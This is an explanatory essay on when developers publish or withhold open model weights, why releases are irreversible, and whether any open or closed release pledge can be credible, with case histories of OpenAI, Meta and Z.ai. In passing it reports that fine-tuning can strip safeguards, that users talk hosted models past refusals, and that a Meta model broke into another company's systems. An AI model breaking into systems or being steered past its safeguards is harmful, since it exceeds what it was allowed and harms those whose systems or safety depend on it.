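# When to restrict open model weights, and whether any release policy can be permanent

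## What does a developer decide when it releases a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Companies that build large language models decide for each model whether to publish the weights, offer access to the model through their own servers, or keep it to themselves. Many researchers, businesses and governments want weights published because this spreads a technology that few organisations can afford to build. Publication also ends the developer's control over who uses the model and for what. The dispute over publication has sharpened as open-weight models have drawn close to the best closed ones. Since January 2026, they have trailed by an average of about four months on the capability index of Epoch AI, a research group.

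### Weights, downloads and hosted access

A language model is a calculation that turns text into numbers, combines them layer by layer with billions or trillions of stored values called weights, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). During training, software feeds the model enormous amounts of text, compares its predictions with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make the predictions slightly better. The developer then saves the weights to files. The program that runs the calculation is short by comparison and fairly standard, so most of what the developer paid for is in those files.

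A model's weights can be very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them. They take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report by 问舟 (2026) for a Chinese technology site. At that size, hardly anyone can run the model at home, though anyone may download it.

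With hosted access, by contrast, the weights stay on the provider's servers. The user types into a web page, or connects a program through an application programming interface (API), and the servers run the calculation and send back the answer. Because every request passes through its machines, the provider can monitor use, refuse a request, block a customer or switch the model off. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs the same calculation on their own or rented hardware, without the developer's involvement.

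NTIA, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, lists customisation first among the consequences of releasing weights. Users can fine-tune downloaded weights, which means training them further on new data, for far less than it costs to build a model. A developer in Taiwan can fine-tune a model to improve its grasp of local language, and somebody else can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. The original developer can also no longer see what people do with the model. Because the model can run locally, a hospital or a bank can use it without sending its records to anyone.

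The same model can be both hosted and downloadable. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Amazon offers its Ergo model through its cloud service, Bedrock, and as a download from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A model is closed when the public has no way to get its weights, so a hosted model is not necessarily closed.

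People often call open-weight models "open source", but developers usually release less than that term implies. Open-source software comes with the human-readable code needed to rebuild the program and a licence to change and share it. The equivalent for a language model would include the training data and training code, which many developers who publish weights withhold. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that outsiders can't reproduce a model from scratch without them. This matters a lot to scientists who want to know why a model behaves as it does. It matters less for misuse, because repurposing a model requires its weights but not its training data.

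### The range of release options

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the choice between "open" and "closed" with a scale based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. The closed end of the scale is no release. Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher started there, when outsiders could read about them but not use them. In the extreme case, nobody outside the company knows the model exists.

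Next comes hosted access for the general public, the form in which most people first met ChatGPT.

Vetted access means that only people or organisations the developer has approved may use the model. It is usually a narrower kind of hosted access. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to confine GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. A developer can also give approved researchers the weights themselves, which gives away much more than hosted access does. Solaiman considered approval requirements unreliable for downloadable models because recipients can pass the files on, but she still counted them as a barrier.

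Staged release gives access in steps, with time between them to look for trouble. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied possible harms. More recently, developers have varied the kind of access instead of the size of the model. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners would get the model first, in controlled settings (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). In October Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model and promised to release the weights on 4 November (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page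 listed the model as proprietary in October, which stopped being accurate two weeks later when Moonshot released the weights as promised.

The remaining options let anyone download the weights. A developer who publishes weights with safeguards might train the model to refuse harmful requests, or use a licence that forbids certain uses. Others can often train the refusals away, and enforcing a licence requires somebody to find the offender and sue. Özcan and her co-authors mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. Commercial terms are probably easier to enforce, because they bind companies that are easy to find. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports, for example, that the licence for Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement.

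Some developers publish weights with few restrictions. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server from which anyone could remove it. After its two weeks of caution, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. A few groups have also published data and code along with the weights, among them BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers that built the language model BLOOM.

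### A release is final, a release policy is not

A developer can move easily along this scale only towards openness. It can publish a closed model's weights later, but nobody can recall weights once the public has them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls such releases "one-directional" and treats this as one of the defining features of the problem.

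A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still withdraw the model after release, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to export two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person, even one living in the United States (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic could not have withdrawn the models this way if their weights had been public, because a host such as Hugging Face can delete a file from its own site but cannot reach the copies that people have already made.

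A legal order could still make a very large open model awkward to use at scale, even though the files would survive, because such models mostly run in commercial data centres. And a closed model stays closed only while its weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI launched its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked within twelve days.

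A developer cannot reverse the release of a model's weights, but it can change its release policy, which covers a whole series of models, including ones nobody has trained yet. Z.ai changed its release procedure between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base model and differ only in later training. During that training, GLM-5.3's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", according to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, and the company introduced a delay in response. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. The change did not affect copies of GLM-5.2 that people already held.

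Publishing a model's weights is permanent, but it does not commit the developer to publishing the weights of later models. Moonshot, for example, could withhold its next model, which would go against expectations but break no commitment. A developer can abandon a policy of openness that goes badly, but the change will apply only to later models, and whatever harm the published ones make possible will continue. NTIA therefore concludes that restrictions work best on models that have not yet been released. It also observes that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model may appear only after its release.

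Although a release cannot be undone, this does not settle the question in favour of withholding the weights. A developer that waits keeps both options, which has some value, but people cannot use the model in the meantime, and that lost time cannot be recovered either.

For those who build on open-weight models, the developer's release policy may matter more than the weights they already have. A government or company can keep a downloaded model forever, but in a fast-moving field it will soon want the next one. Sharma argues that users' real dependence is on these future releases, and notes that Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of China's most advanced models.

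### What openness gives and what it takes away

Amazon (2026) said it published Ergo's weights because customers had told it they wanted to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. Running a model locally keeps sensitive records on site. It also protects users from a provider that changes or withdraws a model without notice. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) weighs this risk against the convenience of hosted services. Researchers benefit because some work on how models function internally requires the weights. Open weights can also help defenders respond to cyberattacks. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in to its systems after the guardrails on leading US models had blocked its requests.

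Openness also lowers the cost of entry for firms that could never train such a model, which weakens the hold on the market of the few that can. Open models are sometimes cheaper to use, but not always. Solaiman and colleagues compared prices in early 2025 and found that a million tokens of output cost $1.10 from the open-weight DeepSeek v3 and $30 from OpenAI's closed GPT-4. But the same quantity cost $16 from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, a dollar more than from Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Running the Llama model on one's own premises required at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors.

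However, a developer that releases a model's weights gives up powers it would keep by hosting the model. It can no longer see how people use the model, so it cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace an incident to an account. It also cannot enforce its safeguards or take the model back. A company that hosts a model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while a corrected set of weights helps only those who choose to install it. Users regularly talk closed models into answers they should refuse, but a provider that notices can close the account and adjust the system. A developer can do neither when people run the weights themselves.

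How much these losses matter depends on the marginal risk, which is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. If a new model only matches one that anyone can already download, its marginal risk is small, even if its abilities look alarming on their own.

### Who decides, in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index to compare open and closed models. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a closed model, ranked highest on that index among publicly available models. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models, and Ergo led the American open-weight models. Amazon's own comparison also lists GLM-5.3 and Mistral Large 4 as open, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as closed. Developers make the initial choice about whether to release weights, but they no longer decide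 alone. The US government has shown that it can interrupt hosted access by order, and by September it was reportedly considering whether to make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. That would put pressure on the platforms that distribute model files and the cloud companies that run them, which have a less visible influence on release. GitHub told NTIA that even material posted publicly online is obscure by default, and that platforms do much to determine whether anyone finds it. A developer can publish weights without these companies' help, as Mistral did, but most users of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro will need to run it in someone else's data centre.

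## Can anyone promise to stay open, or to stay closed, for good?

*Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building a fully open AI search system, warns that a company that relies on fine-tuning one open-weight release after another may reach a "dead end" if the original developer keeps its next model proprietary or publishes it on stricter terms. Such a company would value a promise that every future model will be open. People who worry about misuse would value the opposite promise, that a developer will never publish its weights. A developer that makes either promise has to keep it in circumstances nobody can foresee, and the people hearing the promise know this.

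### What makes a promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise that its maker will still have reason to keep, or can be forced to keep, when keeping it becomes burdensome. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Thomas Schelling (1956) described the essence of it as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. If he only announces that $16,000 is his limit, a seller who knows what the house is worth to him will wait for a better offer. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Buying the house at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so the seller can see that he would rather walk away.

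Schelling also explained how such devices fail. The seller can find the third party and offer him a modest sum to cancel the bet. A promise backed by reputation works only if the public can observe both the promise and what its maker later does. Schelling counted the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges, since few people will lend to or sign a contract with a company that no court can force to keep its promises.

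Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a well-meaning and well-informed government has trouble keeping its promises. Suppose it wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will build no dams there. Once people have built houses on the plain, its best choice is to protect them. People can foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. This problem is called time inconsistency, because the plan that is best today stops being the best choice after other people have acted on their expectations. Kydland and Prescott won the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for this insight.

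They also put it in mathematical form. Take two periods, and let S stand for social welfare, x₁ and x₂ for what people do in each period, and π₂ for the government's policy in the second. People choose x₁ partly according to the π₂ they expect. A government that waits until the second period and then picks the best π₂ treats x₁ as settled, and so leaves out this term:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

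The first bracket is how much the expected policy changes people's earlier behaviour, and the second is how much that change is worth. Unless one of them is zero, a government that makes the best choice at every moment gets a worse result than one that could bind itself to a policy at the start.

A developer of open-weight models can face the same problem. At first it wants programmers to build on its models, so it wants them to believe that later models will be open too. Once they have built on them, it may earn more by closing the next one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, foresaw such a change in a 2016 email to Elon Musk, which OpenAI (2024) published. He wrote that as the organisation got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". In the next sentence, quoted in VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*, he called sharing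 everything the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

### The argument applied to model weights

In 2017, the philosopher Nick Bostrom came close to applying this reasoning to AI releases in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, though he wrote more about source code and scientific ideas than about weights. Some people hoped that openness would stop a small group from keeping the benefits of advanced AI for itself, while others might prefer a project to start out open and close once the technology became dangerous. Bostrom pointed out that these ideas conflict, because if a project can close at the critical moment, its earlier openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share what comes later. He allowed that openness might become hard to reverse, either because it had become a cultural norm or because developers had made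 promises they could not easily escape. He thought this could make development safer, because a developer that expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to put speed ahead of safety.

*Open Weight Durability* (2026), an essay by an admirer of open-weight models, makes a similar argument about weights but doesn't frame it in terms of commitment. Its author believes the leaders of open laboratories are sincere but suspects they would stop publishing if stopping became valuable enough. For example, a Chinese laboratory whose models overtook Claude and GPT would probably keep the weights private.

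Mark Zuckerberg declined to promise that Meta would stay open, although the company was then a leading publisher of open weights. "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do," he told Dwarkesh Patel in an April 2024 interview titled *Mark Zuckerberg*. When Patel asked whether he would publish a safe model that had cost $10 billion to develop, he answered, "As long as it's helping us then yeah."

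There seems to be no standard source that turns these pieces into a full argument about model weights. The following version is a reconstruction:

1. A permanent position on release covers models that nobody has trained yet, and nobody knows what those models will be able to do.
2. Some of them could make the promise very costly to keep.
3. No penalty that the promise-maker can realistically arrange for itself outweighs that cost.
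4. Informed listeners will therefore discount the promise.

The claim about unknown capabilities is hard to dispute. Z.ai did not foresee how quickly GLM-5.3 would learn to hack, even though it was already training the model. Testing a finished model does not fully establish what it will be able to do, either. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that improvements made after release can take a model well beyond what the original safety tests found.

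Keeping a promise to stay open may be dangerous, or it may simply mean losing profit. A model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or it could be so far ahead of its rivals that giving it away would mean giving up a fortune.

The claim about penalties is the easiest to attack, because it depends on what penalties people can devise. The usual penalty is a loss of reputation. Schelling observed that many agreements hold only because each side wants to keep dealing with the other, so the threat of lost trust can be no stronger than the desire for those future dealings. A developer might reasonably give them up for one extraordinary model. A government that writes its promise into law can usually repeal the law.

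Some observers already doubt that openness will last. In late July 2026 the US government floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models, and by the end of the following week 235 companies had signed a letter supporting open weights, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written the next month, grants that this coalition is strong and sincere. The blogger, who is neutral on the issue, still expects governments to ban open weights soon after the first serious incident. If officials promised today never to do so, they would be in the same position as the government that promised not to build dams.

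### A worked example

Suppose a developer has pledged to publish the weights of every model, and would lose 15 units of trust by breaking the pledge. The number is invented and the units don't matter.

The developer's next model turns out to be safe. Keeping the weights private would earn the developer an extra 12, but breaking its pledge would lose it 15, so it keeps the pledge and publishes the weights.

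The model after that is dangerous. The developer would lose 40 by publishing it, through lawsuits, government retaliation and damage to its reputation. It would lose only 15 by breaking the pledge, so it withholds the weights and loses 25 less than if it had published. Anyone who knew these figures could have predicted this when the developer made the pledge.

Raising the penalty above 40 would make the developer keep its pledge in both cases, but only by forcing it to release the dangerous model. With a penalty of 50, for example, the developer would publish that model and lose 40 rather than break the pledge and lose 50, even though without the penalty it would much prefer to withhold the model.

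Suppose the developer had instead pledged to publish every model except dangerous ones. This is a conditional commitment, a promise that names beforehand the circumstances in which the policy will change. The developer publishes the safe model and withholds the dangerous one, this time without breaking a promise. The original penalty of 15 is enough, since it only has to exceed the 12 that the developer could gain by closing a safe model.

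A promise to stay open can be useful even if it might not hold for good. Suppose a developer withholds only dangerous models, and each new model has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, independently of the others. The chance that the developer will publish all of the next ten is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35%, so nobody should plan on getting all of them. But a business that needs only the next model can be 90% confident of getting it, which may well be good enough.

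The example also assumes that the developer itself suffers the harm from the dangerous release. Suppose instead that other people suffer most of the harm, and the developer's own share is 10. The developer will then publish the dangerous model to avoid losing 15 in trust. Its pledge of openness is credible, but keeping it harms other people. Other things being equal, a developer's promise to publish everything is more believable the less the developer loses when a release goes wrong.

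### The promise never to publish

The same reasoning applies to a promise of permanent secrecy, but different events give a developer reason to break it. Suppose that if a developer published a model, it would gain 25 from new users and goodwill, lose 40 from the resulting misuse, and lose 15 for breaking a pledge of secrecy. Publishing would leave it 30 worse off, so it keeps the pledge. Then a rival publishes an equivalent model. Criminals can now use the rival's model, so the developer's own release would add almost no misuse. Publishing would leave the developer about 10 better off, even after the penalty for breaking its pledge.

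Rivals tend to supply such substitutes. When DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it put capable reasoning models outside the control of any one American laboratory. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) concludes that the release shortened whatever advantage the United States could have gained by withholding its own models. RedMonk dates a jump in the usefulness of closed models to November 2025 and judges that open-weight models had reached that level by the summer of 2026. OpenAI published no language model weights for six years after GPT-2, though it had not promised permanent secrecy. It resumed in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

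A developer that promises not to publish its weights also cannot be sure that nobody will leak or steal them. Meta had offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers when they leaked in March 2023. After a theft, criminals could use the model while law-abiding researchers still had no access, even if the developer kept its promise.

The danger of releasing a model sometimes passes. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly because it might be used to flood the internet with spam. Spammers now have far better tools, so nobody would be safer if OpenAI had kept GPT-2 secret. A model that finds security flaws may likewise become less dangerous as software companies fix the flaws it can find.

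In one respect, permanent secrecy is harder to promise than openness. A developer that publishes a model makes the irreversible sacrifice Schelling described, at least for that model, but it has no equivalent way to commit to secrecy. It can withhold the weights for ten years and still publish them later. It could delete them, but then nobody could use the model through hosted access either, and the developer would still know how to train another. Bostrom saw a practical advantage in this flexibility. If closed projects can open more easily than open projects can close, a project that starts out open gives up a valuable option. But the same flexibility means that people have to take a developer's promise to stay closed forever on trust.

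### Licences, charters and business models

One objection is that developers already make permanent promises in their licences. The Apache licence, which Alibaba chose for a 27-billion-weight version of its Qwen 3.8-Max model, calls its copyright grant perpetual and irrevocable, so the company cannot later tell users to stop. There is some legal doubt about this because, as RedMonk notes, courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights. If it does not, users are probably no worse off, because the developer has no copyright to enforce against them.

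This objection limits the conclusion, because a developer can make particular models available forever, and users can rely on those releases more safely than on almost any hosted service. But a licence covers only the files that come with it. Alibaba, for example, put commercial restrictions on the much larger 2.4-trillion-weight version of the same model. A developer could go further and sign a contract to deliver future weights, but it would then face the same problem as Schelling's house buyer. If a model turned out to be dangerous, the developer's customers might release it from the contract, or a government might forbid it to deliver.

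A nonprofit may be able to bind itself more tightly than a company. It has no shareholders who would profit from closing a model, and its charter can give courts or regulators grounds to intervene if it strays from its purpose. Kydland and Prescott similarly argue that workers who control a government might rationally accept a constitution that forbids them to seize capitalists' wealth, because people save and invest more when they know their savings are safe, which raises wages.

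OpenAI shows how much depends on the wording of a promise. It began as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that Musk sued, alleging that OpenAI had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. OpenAI replied that its mission had never implied publishing artificial general intelligence, and that Musk had agreed with this at the time. Whoever was right about the history, a mission to benefit humanity allows either policy. Money was also a factor. OpenAI says that its nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, while Musk was telling its leaders that they would need billions every year.

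A charter that required OpenAI to publish all its weights would have left much less room for argument, but it would also have required OpenAI to publish a dangerous model. A well-written charter can therefore weaken the argument when a developer is tempted to withhold weights for profit, but not when the reason is danger.

Some companies need no charter because openness makes them money. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and IBM sells consulting and software around its own. *Open Weight Durability* relies on businesses like these, more than on anyone's convictions, to keep open models coming. Their incentives are a better guarantee than a promise while they last, but incentives and the people who interpret them can change. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, which defends open models, says that the window for them "stays open because people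 keep choosing it". At Amazon's 2025 conference, Matt Garman, the head of its cloud business, said of open-weight models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." In 2026 Amazon published the weights of Ergo. When Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, before returning, industry insiders feared that the company's support for open models might fade.

### Openness and secrecy as matters of principle

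Some people see openness as a matter of political freedom and think that weighing harms and benefits misses the point. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, makes this case in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026). He imagines a dissident using AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses a hosted model, the provider can read her questions, and her government may be able to obtain them by legal request or through a spy. She may also not have a credit card that the provider accepts. Running a model on her own laptop avoids these problems. Gladstein has trained activists to use AI tools, and reports that they have built apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. He admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants that activists need.

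Zuckerberg also favoured openness on principle. He told Patel that concentrating AI in a few hands could be as dangerous as spreading it widely, and that he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having a far stronger system than anyone else's. The AI researcher Yann LeCun goes further, calling the dangers of proprietary AI systems "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe" from the misuse of open ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes him in its overview of the debate.

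If LeCun is right about every future model as well as today's, no model will ever be too dangerous to publish, and developers will have no reason except profit to withhold weights. This directly challenges the argument, but accepting it requires great confidence about systems that do not exist yet.

Conviction can also make a promise believable even when keeping it would hurt whoever made it. Schelling remarks that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. People will likewise believe a developer who is known to put openness above every consequence. For that developer, betraying the principle might be worse than a loss of 40. This is an exception to the claim that no penalty is large enough, but it has the same drawback as any large penalty, which is that the developer will publish the dangerous model.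 Such conviction is also more plausible in a person than in an organisation, whose leaders change.

Gladstein's case does not require developers to publish every model. The dissident could still have the capable private assistant she needs if developers withheld the few models that would help somebody design a pathogen. His best reply would be that somebody must then decide which models are too dangerous, and that many governments consider protest dangerous. That is a strong reason to keep exceptions narrow and not let officials decide them alone, but it does not show that there should be no exceptions.

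There is also a principled case for keeping some models closed. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that it would be irresponsible to publish the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. A developer could adopt this rule permanently and avoid most of the argument against permanent promises, because it would know what it was promising and could still publish every other model. It is also hard to see what gain from publishing such a model would outweigh the harm. The rule would be less useful if anyone could already download an equally dangerous model, since secrecy would then protect very little and defenders might have a good use for the weights. Even so, a permanent ban on publishing one kind of model is much easier to believe than a promise never to publish any. Özcan and colleagues reject both blanket policies and would make openness depend on evidence that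 a particular model is safe.

### Simple rules and convenient exceptions

One weakness of conditional pledges is that the developer may abuse the exception. Anyone can see whether a company has published all its weights, but it is much harder to tell whether a model the company calls dangerous really is. Kydland and Prescott prefer simple, easily understood rules because people will notice when a policymaker departs from them. Schelling warns that visible loopholes make a threat less believable, and the same is surely true of a promise.

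In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls an example of this problem from his work on the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to post-war Europe. In 1950 the agency in charge announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not yet decided how much each country would otherwise get. The plan was not convincing, because nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had been rewarded or penalised. A developer that promises to publish its weights "unless there are serious safety concerns" has made much the same mistake.

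Developers also have a commercial motive to stretch such a clause, and outsiders may not be able to tell a commercial delay from a safety delay. RedMonk reports that companies at first delayed releasing weights mostly to review their safety, but that today's delays are more likely to be commercial.

The worked example shows roughly how reliable the checks must be. The developer could earn 12 by closing a safe model, and it can now claim that the model is dangerous. If outsiders always see through a false claim, the developer loses 15 and has no reason to lie. If they see through it only half the time, the expected loss is 7.5, which is less than the 12 it gains by lying. The developer stays honest only if the chance of exposure is above 12/15, or 80%. With weaker checks, the simple pledge would be better at getting safe models published, although the developer would still break it over a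 dangerous one.

This objection means that a conditional promise has to name its exceptions precisely, though it does not justify a permanent one. Naming the exceptions may be difficult. Zuckerberg told Patel that he could not say in the abstract what would make him withhold a model, because a model can be harmful in too many ways. He said Meta had ended up with 18 or 19 categories of harm on its social networks.

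Kydland and Prescott allowed for exceptions to rules. They suggested that Congress might pass economic rules that took effect only after two years, so that nobody could change them on impulse, but they wanted rules to be hard to change "in all but emergency situations". They also note that a policy can depend on events if people can observe those events. A developer could adopt a similar rule, with a long notice period for ordinary changes and a narrow exception for danger that outsiders can verify. It could then accept a heavier penalty for cheating and still be free to withhold a model that really was dangerous. If the penalty for a false claim of danger were 30 instead of 15, a 40% chance of exposure would be enough to keep the developer honest.

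## What has made developers and governments change position so far?

OpenAI, Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba have all changed what they publish since 2019, and the American and Chinese governments have reconsidered what they should allow. Very few of these changes fulfilled a commitment to act if a stated condition was met. Some developers announced a date for publishing or reconsidering, but hardly any said beforehand what finding would change their minds. Outsiders have had to compare the reason each one gave with whatever else it stood to gain.

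### OpenAI from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI's original promise to be open was loose, though critics often accuse the company of breaking it. In its founding announcement of December 2015, which the Future of Life Institute reposted, OpenAI said that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish what they did, in the form of "papers, blog posts, or code", and that it would share any patents with the world. Neither commitment covered model weights. In the charter it adopted in April 2018, OpenAI said that safety and security concerns would probably reduce its publishing in future, but it did not specify which concerns or how serious they would have to be.

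The first test came ten months later, on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, which was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave "concerns about malicious applications" as the reason for withholding the trained model. The company released a much smaller version instead, called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, and said it would discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

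OpenAI released the smallest version, with 124 million weights, that February. It released the 355 million version in May, the 774 million version in August and the full 1.5 billion version on 5 November. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* puts the full version's release 264 days after the announcement.

OpenAI used the intervals between releases to look for harm. Its August report, which *How to Share Dangerous AI* summarises, found no malicious use of the versions then available. This was only partly reassuring, because those versions were weaker than the complete model. OpenAI's research partners had also found that people could rate GPT-2's output as highly as *New York Times* articles, and that machine-written text was very hard to detect. OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, some of which also chose a staged release.

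By November OpenAI had two good reasons to publish the full model. Nobody had found serious misuse, and the model's marginal risk had shrunk because other people could already build it. The record doesn't show which reason mattered more. OpenAI had fixed only the six-month date in advance, and had never said how much misuse would have stopped the release or how many replications would have made further delay pointless.

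Some critics also accused OpenAI of initially calling the full model too dangerous to publish as a way to get publicity. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discussed this accusation within weeks of the announcement. OpenAI may have welcomed the publicity, but if that had been its only aim, it would hardly have needed nine months of partner studies and would have had little reason to publish the full model at the end.

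The larger change followed in June 2020, when OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through its own servers. OpenAI said that selling access would help pay for research, that few outsiders could run so large a model anyway, and that a host can respond to misuse. It now had both commercial and safety reasons to restrict access. The policy lasted much longer than the GPT-2 experiment, and OpenAI was still selling hosted access to its best models in 2026.

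Rivalry seems to explain the partial return to open weights. Shortly after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that the issue was not the company's highest priority. In August, OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models under a permissive licence.

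The gpt-oss release is the only OpenAI case in which a criterion announced beforehand played a real part. OpenAI tested a version of the model it had deliberately trained for misuse and compared the results with the risk thresholds in its published safety framework. A bad enough result could have blocked the release. But those thresholds cannot explain why OpenAI wanted to publish weights in 2025 after declining to for six years.

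### Meta's reservation and what became of it

Mark Zuckerberg made his best-known case for openness in July 2024, when Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1. He called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would spread the benefits of AI and stop a few companies from holding all the power. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, also recalls his commercial argument that Meta does not rely on selling access to models for its revenue, so giving Llama away did not hurt its business as it would a closed provider's. Meta also expected to gain from many outside developers building on its models.

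Zuckerberg had stated his reservation three months earlier on Patel's podcast, where he declined to promise that Meta would publish everything. He said it might not be safe to release the models if their capabilities changed significantly. In the same interview, he said the largest Llama 3 model was still in training and that he hoped to release it later in the year, which Meta did in July.

At the end of July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg sounded more cautious. He said that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every kind of thinking, would raise "novel safety concerns", and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. This was consistent with his 2024 reservation about a change in capability, which he now foresaw. However, he did not name a capability that a Meta model had reached, or one that would determine whether Meta released a model's weights.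 Meta released its next flagship models, the Muse Spark series, without their weights.

Meta moved back towards open release on 10 August 2026. Zuckerberg wrote in a long Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, that the company would "resume releasing some open source models soon". The same day, Meta announced Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough for a personal computer. According to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), developers would also get access to the stronger Muse Spark 1.2, but by a separate route.

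Safety alone probably did not drive the pause. He wrote that Meta could resume "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", which is an organisational reason. He did not say that the dangers he had raised a year earlier had passed, and by some measures they had grown, since a Meta model had broken into another company's systems only days before. Meta had also struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it had less of a lead to give away by publishing and more need of outside developers.

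Zuckerberg's essay argues that openness is safer. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court while being in the wrong, but that courts would become fairer if everybody had one. He thinks the same holds for cybersecurity, and that it would be most dangerous for laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Yet Meta published its small model and kept the weights of the stronger one. He also writes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", which is a good commercial reason to withhold the stronger model's weights.

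Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, doubted that Meta or anyone else could control systems much more capable than people. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open source, but argued that if everyone came to depend on systems Meta designed, only Meta would benefit, however open those systems were.

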